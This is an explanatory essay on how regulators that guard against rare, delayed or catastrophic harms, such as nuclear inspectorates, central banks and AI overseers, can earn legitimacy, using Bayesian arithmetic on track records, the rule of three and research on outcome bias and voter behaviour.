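# The legitimacy of regulators that guard against rare, delayed or catastrophic harm

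## What makes a regulator legitimate

An independent agency is a public body that uses legal powers at arm's length from elected politicians. Examples include most central banks and many nuclear inspectorates, food safety authorities and competition regulators. Their unelected officials make decisions that bind the public, and political theorists have argued for decades about what, if anything, gives them the right to do so. The most common answer is that an agency deserves its power because it produces good results and will have to answer for itself if it stops producing them. This answer works much better for some agencies than for others.

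The Bank of England sets interest rates to hold consumer price inflation at 2%. Statisticians publish a new inflation figure every month. If it is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's Governor must write an open letter to Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, explaining what happened and what the Bank will do about it. Inflation was 3.1% in August 2026, and the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) followed in September. A month later the Chancellor reconfirmed the 2% target, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026). This arrangement is unusually tidy. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reported that the Bank told members of Parliament that open letters and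 yearly resetting of its remit are unusual, but defended the core of the framework.

A nuclear safety authority, such as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses reactors, inspects them and can order them to shut down. Its most important task is to prevent large releases of radioactive material. A good authority may go forty years without such a release, but so may a poor one with some luck.

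### A right and a belief

"Legitimacy" can mean a body's right to make binding decisions (normative legitimacy) or people's belief that it has that right (perceived legitimacy). Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, observes that lawyers and political scientists mostly ask when a regulator should count as legitimate, while sociologists ask when and why people regard it as legitimate. People may accept a regulator because it serves their interests, because they think its aims or procedures are right, or because they can hardly imagine life without it. Acceptance based on self-interest is the most fragile.

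People may believe a regulator has the right to regulate when it does not, or doubt that right when it does. For example, the public may widely trust a nuclear authority because nothing has gone wrong, even as its inspectors grow lax, or lose trust in a scrupulous one overnight because of an accident in another country.

Belief in legitimacy still matters in practice. Scharpf (2009), in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that people who share this belief comply voluntarily with decisions they dislike, so a government needs to do much less policing. The need for such beliefs grows with the sacrifice that the government demands. This is a problem for a safety regulator that closes a profitable plant to prevent an accident that has not happened, because it demands a large sacrifice but can show almost no benefit.

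### Where the right could come from

The standard vocabulary for normative legitimacy comes from an earlier paper by the same political scientist, *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998). He asks what could morally oblige people to obey a collective decision even when it goes against their own preferences, and finds two kinds of argument in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

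Input legitimacy ("by the people") is authority that comes from the people's choice, through elections or elected representatives. The Bank of England has some, because an elected Chancellor sets the inflation target and the Bank's officials only choose the interest rate they think will meet it.

Output legitimacy ("for the people") is authority that comes from solving the problem a body exists to solve. For Scharpf, people have reason to obey government because it can deal with problems they cannot solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. A food safety authority whose inspections reduce poisonings can claim this kind of legitimacy, since no shopper can test every carton of eggs. People often forget that Scharpf's version also forbids government to abuse minorities or serve the private interests of officeholders. An agency that prevented accidents by seizing property arbitrarily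 would therefore fail on output too.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, thought this scheme overlooked what happens between the input and the output, inside what she calls the "black box" of the political system. She named the missing category throughput legitimacy, which is authority that comes from making decisions openly and fairly, with reasons and a chance to object. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the classic regulatory example. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, describes how American judges built on the act as environmental and risk regulation grew in the 1960s and 1970s, until agencies had to produce an elaborate record of their findings and reasons before issuing a rule. Opponents of a rule can then challenge those reasons in court.

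These sources interact, and output in particular seems to depend on the others. Schmidt objects to the assumption that a policy must be good because independent regulators produced it. She argues that people within a country accept the decisions of unelected bodies because those bodies work in the "shadow of politics", meaning that elected politicians created them and can still change them or their decisions. Results also have to fit what people value. A regulator could cut a risk to almost nothing but cause losses of jobs or electricity that the public would never have agreed to.

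A little experimental evidence bears on perceived legitimacy. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) reports a laboratory study in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which was donated to one of ten listed organisations. By default, the recipient was chosen at random, but participants could pay for rules that gave them a say. The more influence a rule gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly for the result it would bring rather than for its own sake. The participants were mostly students choosing where a donation went, so the finding may not carry over to a field such as reactor safety. If it does, giving people a vote will do little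 for a regulator's perceived legitimacy when nobody can see what the vote achieved.

### Why legislatures hand power over

The older explanation for independent agencies was that politicians do not know enough to write detailed technical rules and keep them up to date. Majone doubts that this fully explains them, since elected politicians write detailed tax law and can hire experts. He gives more weight to credible commitment. Any election may bring in a new government, and no legislature can bind the next one, so a politician's promise about policy ten years from now is hard to believe. Giving the decision to a body outside the electoral cycle makes the promise more credible.

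One of Majone's examples is American utilities in the early twentieth century. Once a company had sunk its money into immovable pipes and wires, a city government could try to win votes by forcing prices below cost, and investors knew this. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created commissions to regulate utilities in place of the cities. Majone notes that some economic historians think the states did this to keep cities from scaring off investment.

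Safety regulation has the same structure over a longer period. Politicians have little incentive to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next election, and a stronger containment building might prevent an accident that would otherwise happen in 2060. The case for delegation is therefore strongest when the benefit is most distant, which is also when nobody can check whether the benefit arrived. The reason for making the agency independent thus weakens the usual reason for trusting it. This tension is greatest for regulators whose main outcomes are rare, delayed or catastrophic, which may be called rare-disaster regulators.

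The commitment argument has critics. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the European Union, traces how bodies such as the European Central Bank built their authority by presenting themselves as guardians of the long run, and argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated now that so much of their work is emergency management. Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, add that in fields prone to highly visible accidents, politicians can use an independent regulator to deflect blame. A legislature that delegates mainly for that reason gives the public little reason to defer to the regulator.

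Majone holds that elected politicians, whatever their motive for delegating, can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. In his view, even a well-designed agency has to earn its own authority. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed conditions that a legislature should meet before it delegates.

### Accountability by results

Majone thinks a large part of that authority can come from accountability by results, which means judging and sanctioning a body by the outcomes it achieves against a stated goal. According to a European Commission summary of remarks he made in 2002, agencies that do not answer directly to voters must accept this kind of accountability. He adds that it works only if the agency is strictly committed to specific objectives. The public can see when an agency fails at its only goal, but an agency with five goals can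 usually point to one that went well. When a decision affects other values, as when an environmental rule eliminates jobs, Majone wants elected politicians to settle the conflict openly.

Majone's *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014) compares the European Central Bank with the European Commission. The Bank was supposed to have one overriding objective, price stability, so anyone could measure its performance against the inflation statistics. The Commission had collected so many functions that nobody could say how well it was doing overall. Majone had warned in 1996 that doubts about an unelected body's legitimacy grow in proportion to its role.

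The same contrast exists within the Bank of England. Its Monetary Policy Committee has the 2% inflation target. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has financial stability as its primary objective and support for the government's economic policy as its secondary one. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the Chancellor thanks the committee for making the system more resilient, and also sets out hopes for growth, for the international competitiveness of British rules and for wider access to home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability". These are reasonable aims for a government. But if the committee loosens mortgage limits and no crisis follows for eight years, it is very hard to tell whether it struck the right balance or was lucky.

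In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank later bought well over a trillion euros of bonds and other assets. Even in this showcase example, Bovens and Schillemans write, nobody really knows the long-term consequences. They argue that unelected bodies rely most of all on output legitimacy, which is fine while things go well but "a rather feeble basis" in a crisis. This weakness matters for rare-disaster regulators because they exist to deal with crises.

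### Where accountability breaks

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what it has done and justify it. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He also describes accountability as retrospective, since the actor explains its conduct after the fact.

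The inflation target makes the central bank accountable on a short cycle. The monthly inflation figure and the Governor's letter provide the information, a parliamentary committee can question the Governor in person, and a Governor who keeps missing the target risks a damaged reputation and an early end to a career. Rare, delayed and catastrophic outcomes each disrupt a different part of this cycle.

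When harmful outcomes are rare, a forum has little information about what a regulator has achieved. Thirty years of reactor operation without an accident are equally consistent with a careful regulator, an idle one and a lucky one. The regulator can still report how many inspections it carried out and how it reached its decisions, and Bovens counts such things as information. But they describe effort and procedure, and a forum that judges by results needs to know what the effort achieved.

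Delay mainly weakens the debate. Asbestos is the standard case, because the diseases it causes usually appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. By then the deaths are on record, so there is plenty of information. But the forum has no one to question, because the officials who permitted the exposure have retired or died, and it is hard to reconstruct what they knew and what else they could have done. A parliament could have summoned them at any time while they were in office, but it would have had no results to question them about. Deciding who caused what, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* includes among the basic tasks of accountability, gets harder every year. Delay also weakens sanctions, because no one can do much to a retired official.

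After a catastrophe, information and debate are usually plentiful, with inquiries that sit for years and publish thousands of pages, but the consequences for the regulator are ineffective. Sanctions work on a central bank because a bad year is bearable and the next year offers a chance to do better, under the same Governor or a new one. If the harm is large enough, there is no such chance, and dismissing the head of the agency repairs nothing. In the extreme case, the forum that would hold the regulator to account may no longer function. The threat of punishment may still make regulators more careful beforehand, and Bovens allows that accountability works partly through anticipation, but it is odd to rely on a safeguard that takes full effect only after the harm has happened.

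A harm can be rare, delayed or catastrophic without being all three. Asbestos disease is delayed but, among heavily exposed workers, far from rare. Airliner crashes are rare, but investigators usually find the cause within a year or two, and the industry survives to learn from it. A major reactor accident is rare and catastrophic but becomes apparent within hours or days. Anyone designing a regulator should work out which of these problems they have, because a remedy for one does not solve the others. Careful records of the reasons for each decision help a later forum judge the regulator when harm is delayed, but they do not make up for the lack of past cases when harm is rare.

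Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the pressing case because the severe harms people fear from it could be rare, delayed and catastrophic at once. The specialised bodies that now oversee it have short track records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades AI governance using Bovens's scheme, gives its top mark only to arrangements where information, debate and judgment all operate before an independent forum that has demonstrated enforcement. It counts accountability as strained wherever the information depends on self-reporting. Good performance would not be enough to establish legitimacy either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns that AI systems which already exercise power over people could work well and still provoke a crisis of legitimacy.

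This section is about whether results can make a regulator of rare, delayed or catastrophic harm legitimate, and what else can if they cannot. It starts with the track record, which most regulators appeal to, and covers how much a record can prove and how far people misread it after a disaster or a long quiet spell. If the record falls short, the regulator might be judged earlier, using a safety standard that outsiders can check in advance and evidence from near misses and trials. Any legitimacy these cannot supply has to come from a democratic mandate, open and fair procedure, or expertise under independent scrutiny. The overseers of frontier AI come last because judging them takes all of these tests together.

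## How much a regulator's record can prove

A regulator's track record consists of the disasters that did and did not happen while it was in charge. A clean record is weak evidence that a nuclear authority regulates well, and a short calculation shows how weak.

### A good authority and a poor one

Suppose a country's nuclear authority is either good or poor. A major accident happens on average once in 500 years under a good authority and once in 50 years under a poor one. In either case, the risk stays the same from year to year. An observer who has no idea which kind the country has starts by treating the two as equally likely.

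When the yearly rate of disasters, r, is constant, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. For the first ten years this gives:

- under a good authority, e^(−10/500) = e^(−0.02) ≈ 0.980, or 98%
- under a poor authority, e^(−10/50) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819, or 82%

So a poor authority will most likely get through its first decade without a disaster. The chance of such a decade is 0.980 under a good authority and 0.819 under a poor one. If an observer starts out thinking the authority is equally likely to be good or poor, then by Bayes' rule ten years without a disaster should raise their confidence that it is good from 50% to about 54%, since 0.980 / (0.980 + 0.819) ≈ 0.54.

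The quiet decade was 0.980 / 0.819 ≈ 1.2 times as likely under a good authority, so it multiplies the odds on "good" by 1.2. A run of t quiet years multiplies those odds by e^(0.018t), where 0.018 is the gap between the two yearly rates (0.020 − 0.002). Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the observer needs e^(0.018t) = 19, which gives t = ln 19 / 0.018 ≈ 164 years.

| Years without a disaster | Chance under a good authority | Chance under a poor authority | Belief that the authority is good |
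|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 54% |
| 40 | 92% | 45% | 67% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% | 86% |
| 164 | 72% | 4% | 95% |

After forty years without an accident, about the length of an inspector's career, the observer should still see a one-in-three chance that the authority is poor. About 28% of good authorities would have an accident before year 164, the point shown in the bottom row, and so would never complete the accident-free record that is supposed to show they are good. The example also assumes that a poor authority allows accidents ten times as often as a good one. If the poor authority allowed one accident in 250 years instead of one in 50, reaching 95% would take about 1,470 years.

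Now suppose the first disaster comes at the end of year ten. The quiet decade still multiplies the odds by 1.2, but the disaster divides them by ten, because disasters are ten times as likely at any given moment under the poor authority. That leaves odds of 0.12 to 1 in the authority's favour, or a probability of 0.12 / 1.12 ≈ 11%. It would take about 128 quiet years to offset a single disaster.

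Even so, someone who had good reason to trust the authority beforehand need not conclude from one accident that it is bad. If an observer's prior, or starting belief, was 90% in favour of "good", perhaps after years of reading its inspection reports, the odds were 9 to 1. The same evidence lowers them to 9 × 0.12 ≈ 1.08 to 1, or about 52%. This observer should still think the authority is slightly more likely than not to be good, although most people would find that hard to accept just after an accident. A second accident soon afterwards would lower the figure to about 10%.

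### The rule of three

The example overstates how much a record can prove, because it assumes that there are only two kinds of authority and that the observer knows the accident rate of each. In practice nobody knows the possible rates in advance. A rough statistical rule for this situation is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its risk per trial is about 3/n.

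The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if each trial has a probability p of disaster. Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very close to −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, n clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

To support the claim that each reactor has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per year, a regulator needs about 30,000 reactor-years without one (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A country with 50 reactors would need 600 years. In the example of the good authority, the country needed 164 years without an accident to rule out the single alternative of one accident in 50 years. By the same rule, it would need 1,500 years to rule out every accident rate worse than one in 500 years.

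The result is only an upper bound. A regulator with twenty clean years may be excellent, but many regulators that are much worse could have the same record.

### Testing aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to take over the controls of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average time to a first failure to 114 years, and one failure is still far too few for a decent estimate. The two NASA researchers concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such reliability.

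Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' rule to show that an observer who starts with no view of a system's reliability, and then watches it run for some period without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. In general, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). By the same formula, people who know only that a nuclear authority has had forty years without an accident should put the chance of one at one half over the next forty years and one fifth over the next ten.

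Even a long run of sound approvals gives limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior view should give it a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of succeeding next time. By the same formula, if a regulator has approved ten designs and all were sound, the observer should still put the chance that the eleventh is unsound at 8%, which is too high when a failure could be catastrophic.

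The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimates how far such cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. This is the rule of three, with miles as the trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

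*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that the estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and two companies, assume a bell-shaped distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposed a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. A better method may well reduce the number of miles needed. But the figure of 275 million miles does not rely on that distribution, and it is already a minimum because it assumes no deaths.

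Kalra and Paddock also point out that the safer self-driving cars become, the harder it is to measure their safety. The same is true of regulators, because a competent one prevents more of the events needed to estimate its competence.

### Why airliners are an exception

Jet airliners seem to be a counterexample to this. Regulators require their critical systems to be extremely reliable and approve each new type before it carries passengers, and the aircraft turn out to be about as safe as promised. If aviation regulators can achieve this, perhaps nuclear regulators can too.

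Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that the success of airliners should make people more doubtful about other technologies of this kind. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives the reasoning in detail. Officially, the US Federal Aviation Administration works out the reliability of a new aircraft from tests and mathematical models, but according to Downer it really relies on the service history of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical planes, airlines fly them almost continuously, and each new type differs only slightly from the last. When manufacturers adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials, air forces had already used both for decades. Investigators also work exceptionally hard to find the cause of each crash, and the lessons remain useful because the designs change so little.

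Concorde was an exception, with a new wing, new alloys and a cruising speed more than twice that of an ordinary jet. It flew for 24 years before its only fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, but only fourteen entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in all. Even if none had crashed, the rule of three would have supported a risk estimate no lower than about 1 in 17,000 per flight. Downer calculates that the one crash made Concorde about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, although people often remember its record as good.

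Reactors are more like Concorde. About 400 were operating worldwide in 2011, and Downer estimates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that the American regulator requires. Reactors also differ in type, generation and site. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant to a plant's safety, then so are those plants' accident-free years.

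This may be a little too strong. Reactors of different designs still have similar pumps, similar operators and owners with similar incentives, so the pooled record has some value, mainly for refuting claims. Estimates that Downer cites put the historical rate at one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, much higher than official assessments had predicted. A few thousand reactor-years are enough to cast serious doubt on a forecast of one accident in a million reactor-years, but confirming such a forecast would take far more.

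### What 271 million miles can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020. They also show 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or a death, or about 3 against an expected 58.

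The exact percentages are uncertain. Waymo chose the comparison, although it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so the company adjusts the human injury rate upwards using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap. Injury crashes are common enough to count, so a road safety regulator could defend its approval of these cars by pointing to results, much as a central bank defends its interest rates.

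The mileage is only just becoming large enough to be informative about deaths. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it gives no separate death rate. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even 271 million miles without a death would therefore barely support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than the average American driver. It would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death to show directly that they cut deaths by 82%, as they seem to cut injuries. The fall in serious crashes is still encouraging, because most deaths come from the same sorts of crash. But software may make mistakes that human drivers do not, and the resulting crashes could have a different ratio of deaths to injuries.

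The risk of a whole fleet failing at once is better measured over days than over miles. Suppose a faulty update or a cyberattack could make every car misbehave on the same day. A thousand cars on the road that day then amount to roughly one trial of this risk, so the extra miles they drive add little evidence. If a fleet has operated for 2,000 days without such an event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 2,000 per day, or about one every 22 months.

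### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations so far assume that bad regulation soon leads to disaster, but the harm can take years to appear, as it did with New Zealand's leaky buildings. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how the country replaced detailed building rules with general performance goals in 1991 and allowed private certifiers to approve buildings. Builders took up cheaper wall cladding, and water got in. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but it became a public scandal only in 2002, with reports of up to 18,000 affected homes. In 1993 a minister could have pointed to more freedom for builders, cheaper methods and no visible harm.

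Delay changes the two-authority calculation. If harm takes twenty years to surface, any disaster in an authority's first twenty years results from its predecessors' decisions. If those years pass without a disaster, the odds should therefore remain unchanged, without even the small gain of 1.2 per decade. An official who serves for five years may take the blame or credit for someone else's work.

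The arithmetic also assumes that the technology stays the same. If an industry adopts a fundamentally new design every ten years, the observer in the example reaches 54% and then has to start again. How much of the old record carries over depends on how similar the new design is to the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure that similarity for software. They ask, for instance, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a system that carries out the pilot's commands in flight. Developers of frontier AI replace their leading models within months, so most of a regulator's record in that field would concern systems that hardly anyone still uses.

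The rule of three treats each unit-year as a separate trial, which is wrong if one event can strike many units together. Suppose fifty banks operate for twenty years without failing. If their risks are independent, they provide 1,000 bank-years of evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% a year. But if all fifty have lent heavily against the same overpriced houses, the country has had something like twenty trials, and the upper bound is 15% a year. Downer notes a similar disagreement in the nuclear case, over whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three.

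Butler and Finelli show how badly a clean record can mislead. A common way to make software safer is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when two or more versions are wrong together. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two fail together once in 10 million hours because their programmers made similar mistakes. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently, and calculate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

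The last gap is the missing counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the regulator. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury thanks to its cars. Nobody can name those people, because the figure is the difference between the crashes that happened and the crashes that human drivers would have had on average. It is believable because there are so many human drivers to compare with. A nuclear authority has no such comparison, since no country runs a second set of reactors without an inspectorate. For the leaky buildings, May had to look abroad. Similar cladding caused problems in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, but the rules there were more detailed and the authorities responded sooner. May infers that New Zealand's old rules would not have prevented the problem but would very likely have kept it from becoming a crisis. This is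 a reasonable inference from two or three cases, but many disasters have even fewer cases to compare.

The observer in the example assumed the danger was real and considered only whether the authority was good or poor. Other people might think reactors would be safe even with no authority. On their view a quiet decade had a 100% chance of happening, compared with 98% under a good authority in a dangerous world. If no one can see what would have happened without the regulator, each quiet year counts slightly in favour of the claim that the regulator is unnecessary. This evidence accumulates the longer the regulator succeeds.

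### Judging by expected results

Defenders of output legitimacy reply that a regulator's real product is lower risk, and that disasters are only a noisy sign of that risk. Suppose a major accident would cost £100 billion. Compared with a poor authority, the good one in the example prevents an average of 0.018 accidents a year, which is worth £1.8 billion a year. It provides this benefit every year, including years when nothing would have gone wrong anyway. They conclude that people should judge a regulator by its expected results, meaning the outcomes its work makes more or less likely, weighted by their probability, and not by the outcomes that happen to occur.

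This reply seems right as an account of normative legitimacy. A good authority's decisions are no less justified if bad luck brings an accident in its third year, and a poor authority doesn't gain a right to rule by getting through forty years without one, whatever its reputation. The reply also explains why it can make sense to set up a regulator for a disaster that has never happened.

It does much less for accountability by results, which needs outcomes that a parliament or a voter can see, because nobody can see a probability. If a supporter starts out 90% sure that the authority is good and a sceptic only 10% sure, ten quiet years should move the supporter to about 91.5% and the sceptic to about 12%. They disagree almost as much as before, although both have watched the same record and reasoned perfectly. The sceptic would need about 122 quiet years to reach even odds.

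Their opinion depends on their prior belief, so the question becomes where that belief comes from. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for someone to test software for a thousand hours and conclude that it will probably run for a million, they must, in effect, have believed so before the test began. They add that such a belief needs a scientific foundation. For a regulator that guards against rare disasters, the foundation is usually a model, such as an analysis of how often each part of a reactor fails and which combinations of failures would release radiation.

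Citizens who want to check expected results must therefore trust the model, which may well deserve their trust but is open to the same doubts as the record. It depends on assumptions about which failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli found that no feasible test could establish this. It also has to include every important way for things to go wrong. Downer reports that Fukushima's safety assessments rested on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about the independence of the backup generators. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after twenty years and noted that engineers could now simulate enormous amounts of testing. But the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation, and the program that marks its answers right or wrong, are reliable.

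Outsiders can still check parts of a model. Pumps and valves fail often enough for anyone with the maintenance records to compare the real failure rates with the assumed ones, and a rival team can rerun the analysis with different assumptions. These checks are valuable because they give the citizen some evidence for trusting the model. But the citizen has to trust the rival team's expertise too, and the most important assumptions, about rare combinations of failures, have the least data behind them. A citizen who accepts a regulator because of its expected results is mostly relying on the people who built and reviewed the model, and needs some reason other than the record to think they did it well.

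Littlewood and Strigini observed that official requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The emergency protection system of a reactor then planned for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for the equivalent system at the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier. Engineers had not made matching progress in showing that a system meets such a limit. When the evidence cannot show that a system meets the requirement, they think society can honestly either decline to use the system or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first, and openly treat that as a political decision about how much risk is acceptable.

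## Judging a regulator after a disaster, or after years without one

Most people judge a regulator by what has happened rather than by working through probabilities. They therefore have vivid evidence after a disaster but almost none in the years between disasters.

### What voters reward

Governments spend money on natural disasters before and after they happen, so researchers can check which kind of spending wins votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with the local vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, mostly payments to people who had suffered losses, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so the results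 can't simply reflect some counties being more loyal or more flood-prone than others.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when a project started and finished within a single presidential term. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not relief money for shared needs such as clearing debris.

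Even so, preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Given their standard error, the long-run figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Federal emergency officials told the researchers that the emphasis on relief grew partly because public criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help the victims.

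Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, state voters approved nine of the eleven disaster preparedness measures that legislatures put to them at general elections.

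The survey sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor. More importantly, respondents learned what each governor had spent, which hardly anyone knows in a real election. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters' lack of this information explains the earlier result. If so, both studies can be right, and voters want prevention but rarely notice it. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

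Voters may need to believe that preparedness spending works, not just know about it. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. When they knew only what the candidates had tried to do, they favoured relief. When they learned that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued them about as much as effective relief. People there can see whether a drainage channel works because the region floods almost every year, but people living near a reactor may never find out whether its containment building works.

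Even fully rational voters can behave this way. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who know that politicians spend too little on prevention and re-elect them anyway. Hartmann explains that these voters know neither how likely a disaster is nor which politicians are corrupt. Corrupt politicians can profit from unnecessary prevention projects, so spending on prevention looks suspicious. Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption drove opinion in Malawi, but a regulator may meet similar suspicion when it asks for a bigger budget to fight a danger that only its own experts can see.

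### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. Was that a good decision?

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates cases like this one, sometimes adding that the patient had lived and sometimes that he had died. The students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern across five studies of medical decisions and gambles. Participants generally said, when asked, that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still depended on them.

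The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, who each rated both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues with 692 people online, found the bias again. Each person saw only one outcome, which is closer to a parliament's position after an accident.

Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, beyond what the outcome reveals about the decision's quality. The patient's death reveals nothing about the doctor's decision, because everyone already knew about the 8% risk. The public can learn something about a regulator from an accident at a nuclear plant, because the public doesn't know the true risk and the regulator may have misjudged it. *Learning about Voter Rationality* makes the related point that events outside politicians' control can change how rational people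 vote, because they change what voters can learn about those politicians.

So people should think less of a regulator after a disaster, but it is hard to know how much less. In the earlier calculation, an observer who had trusted the authority was roughly undecided about it after one accident, so losing all trust in it would be an overreaction. Outcome bias also favours the regulator when people treat ten years without a disaster as proof that it is good.

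Hindsight makes this worse. People who know how events turned out overestimate how easily they could have predicted them, mostly without realizing it. An inquiry can therefore exaggerate how clear the warnings were and then judge officials too harshly for missing them.

### Asking how officials decided

An obvious remedy is to judge officials by how they reached their decisions. Psychologists call this process accountability and contrast it with outcome accountability, under which people answer only for results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed the experiments comparing the two and found that most favoured process. People who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly and gave probability estimates that better matched how often things happened. They were also less likely to keep funding a failing project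 just because they had already spent so much on it.

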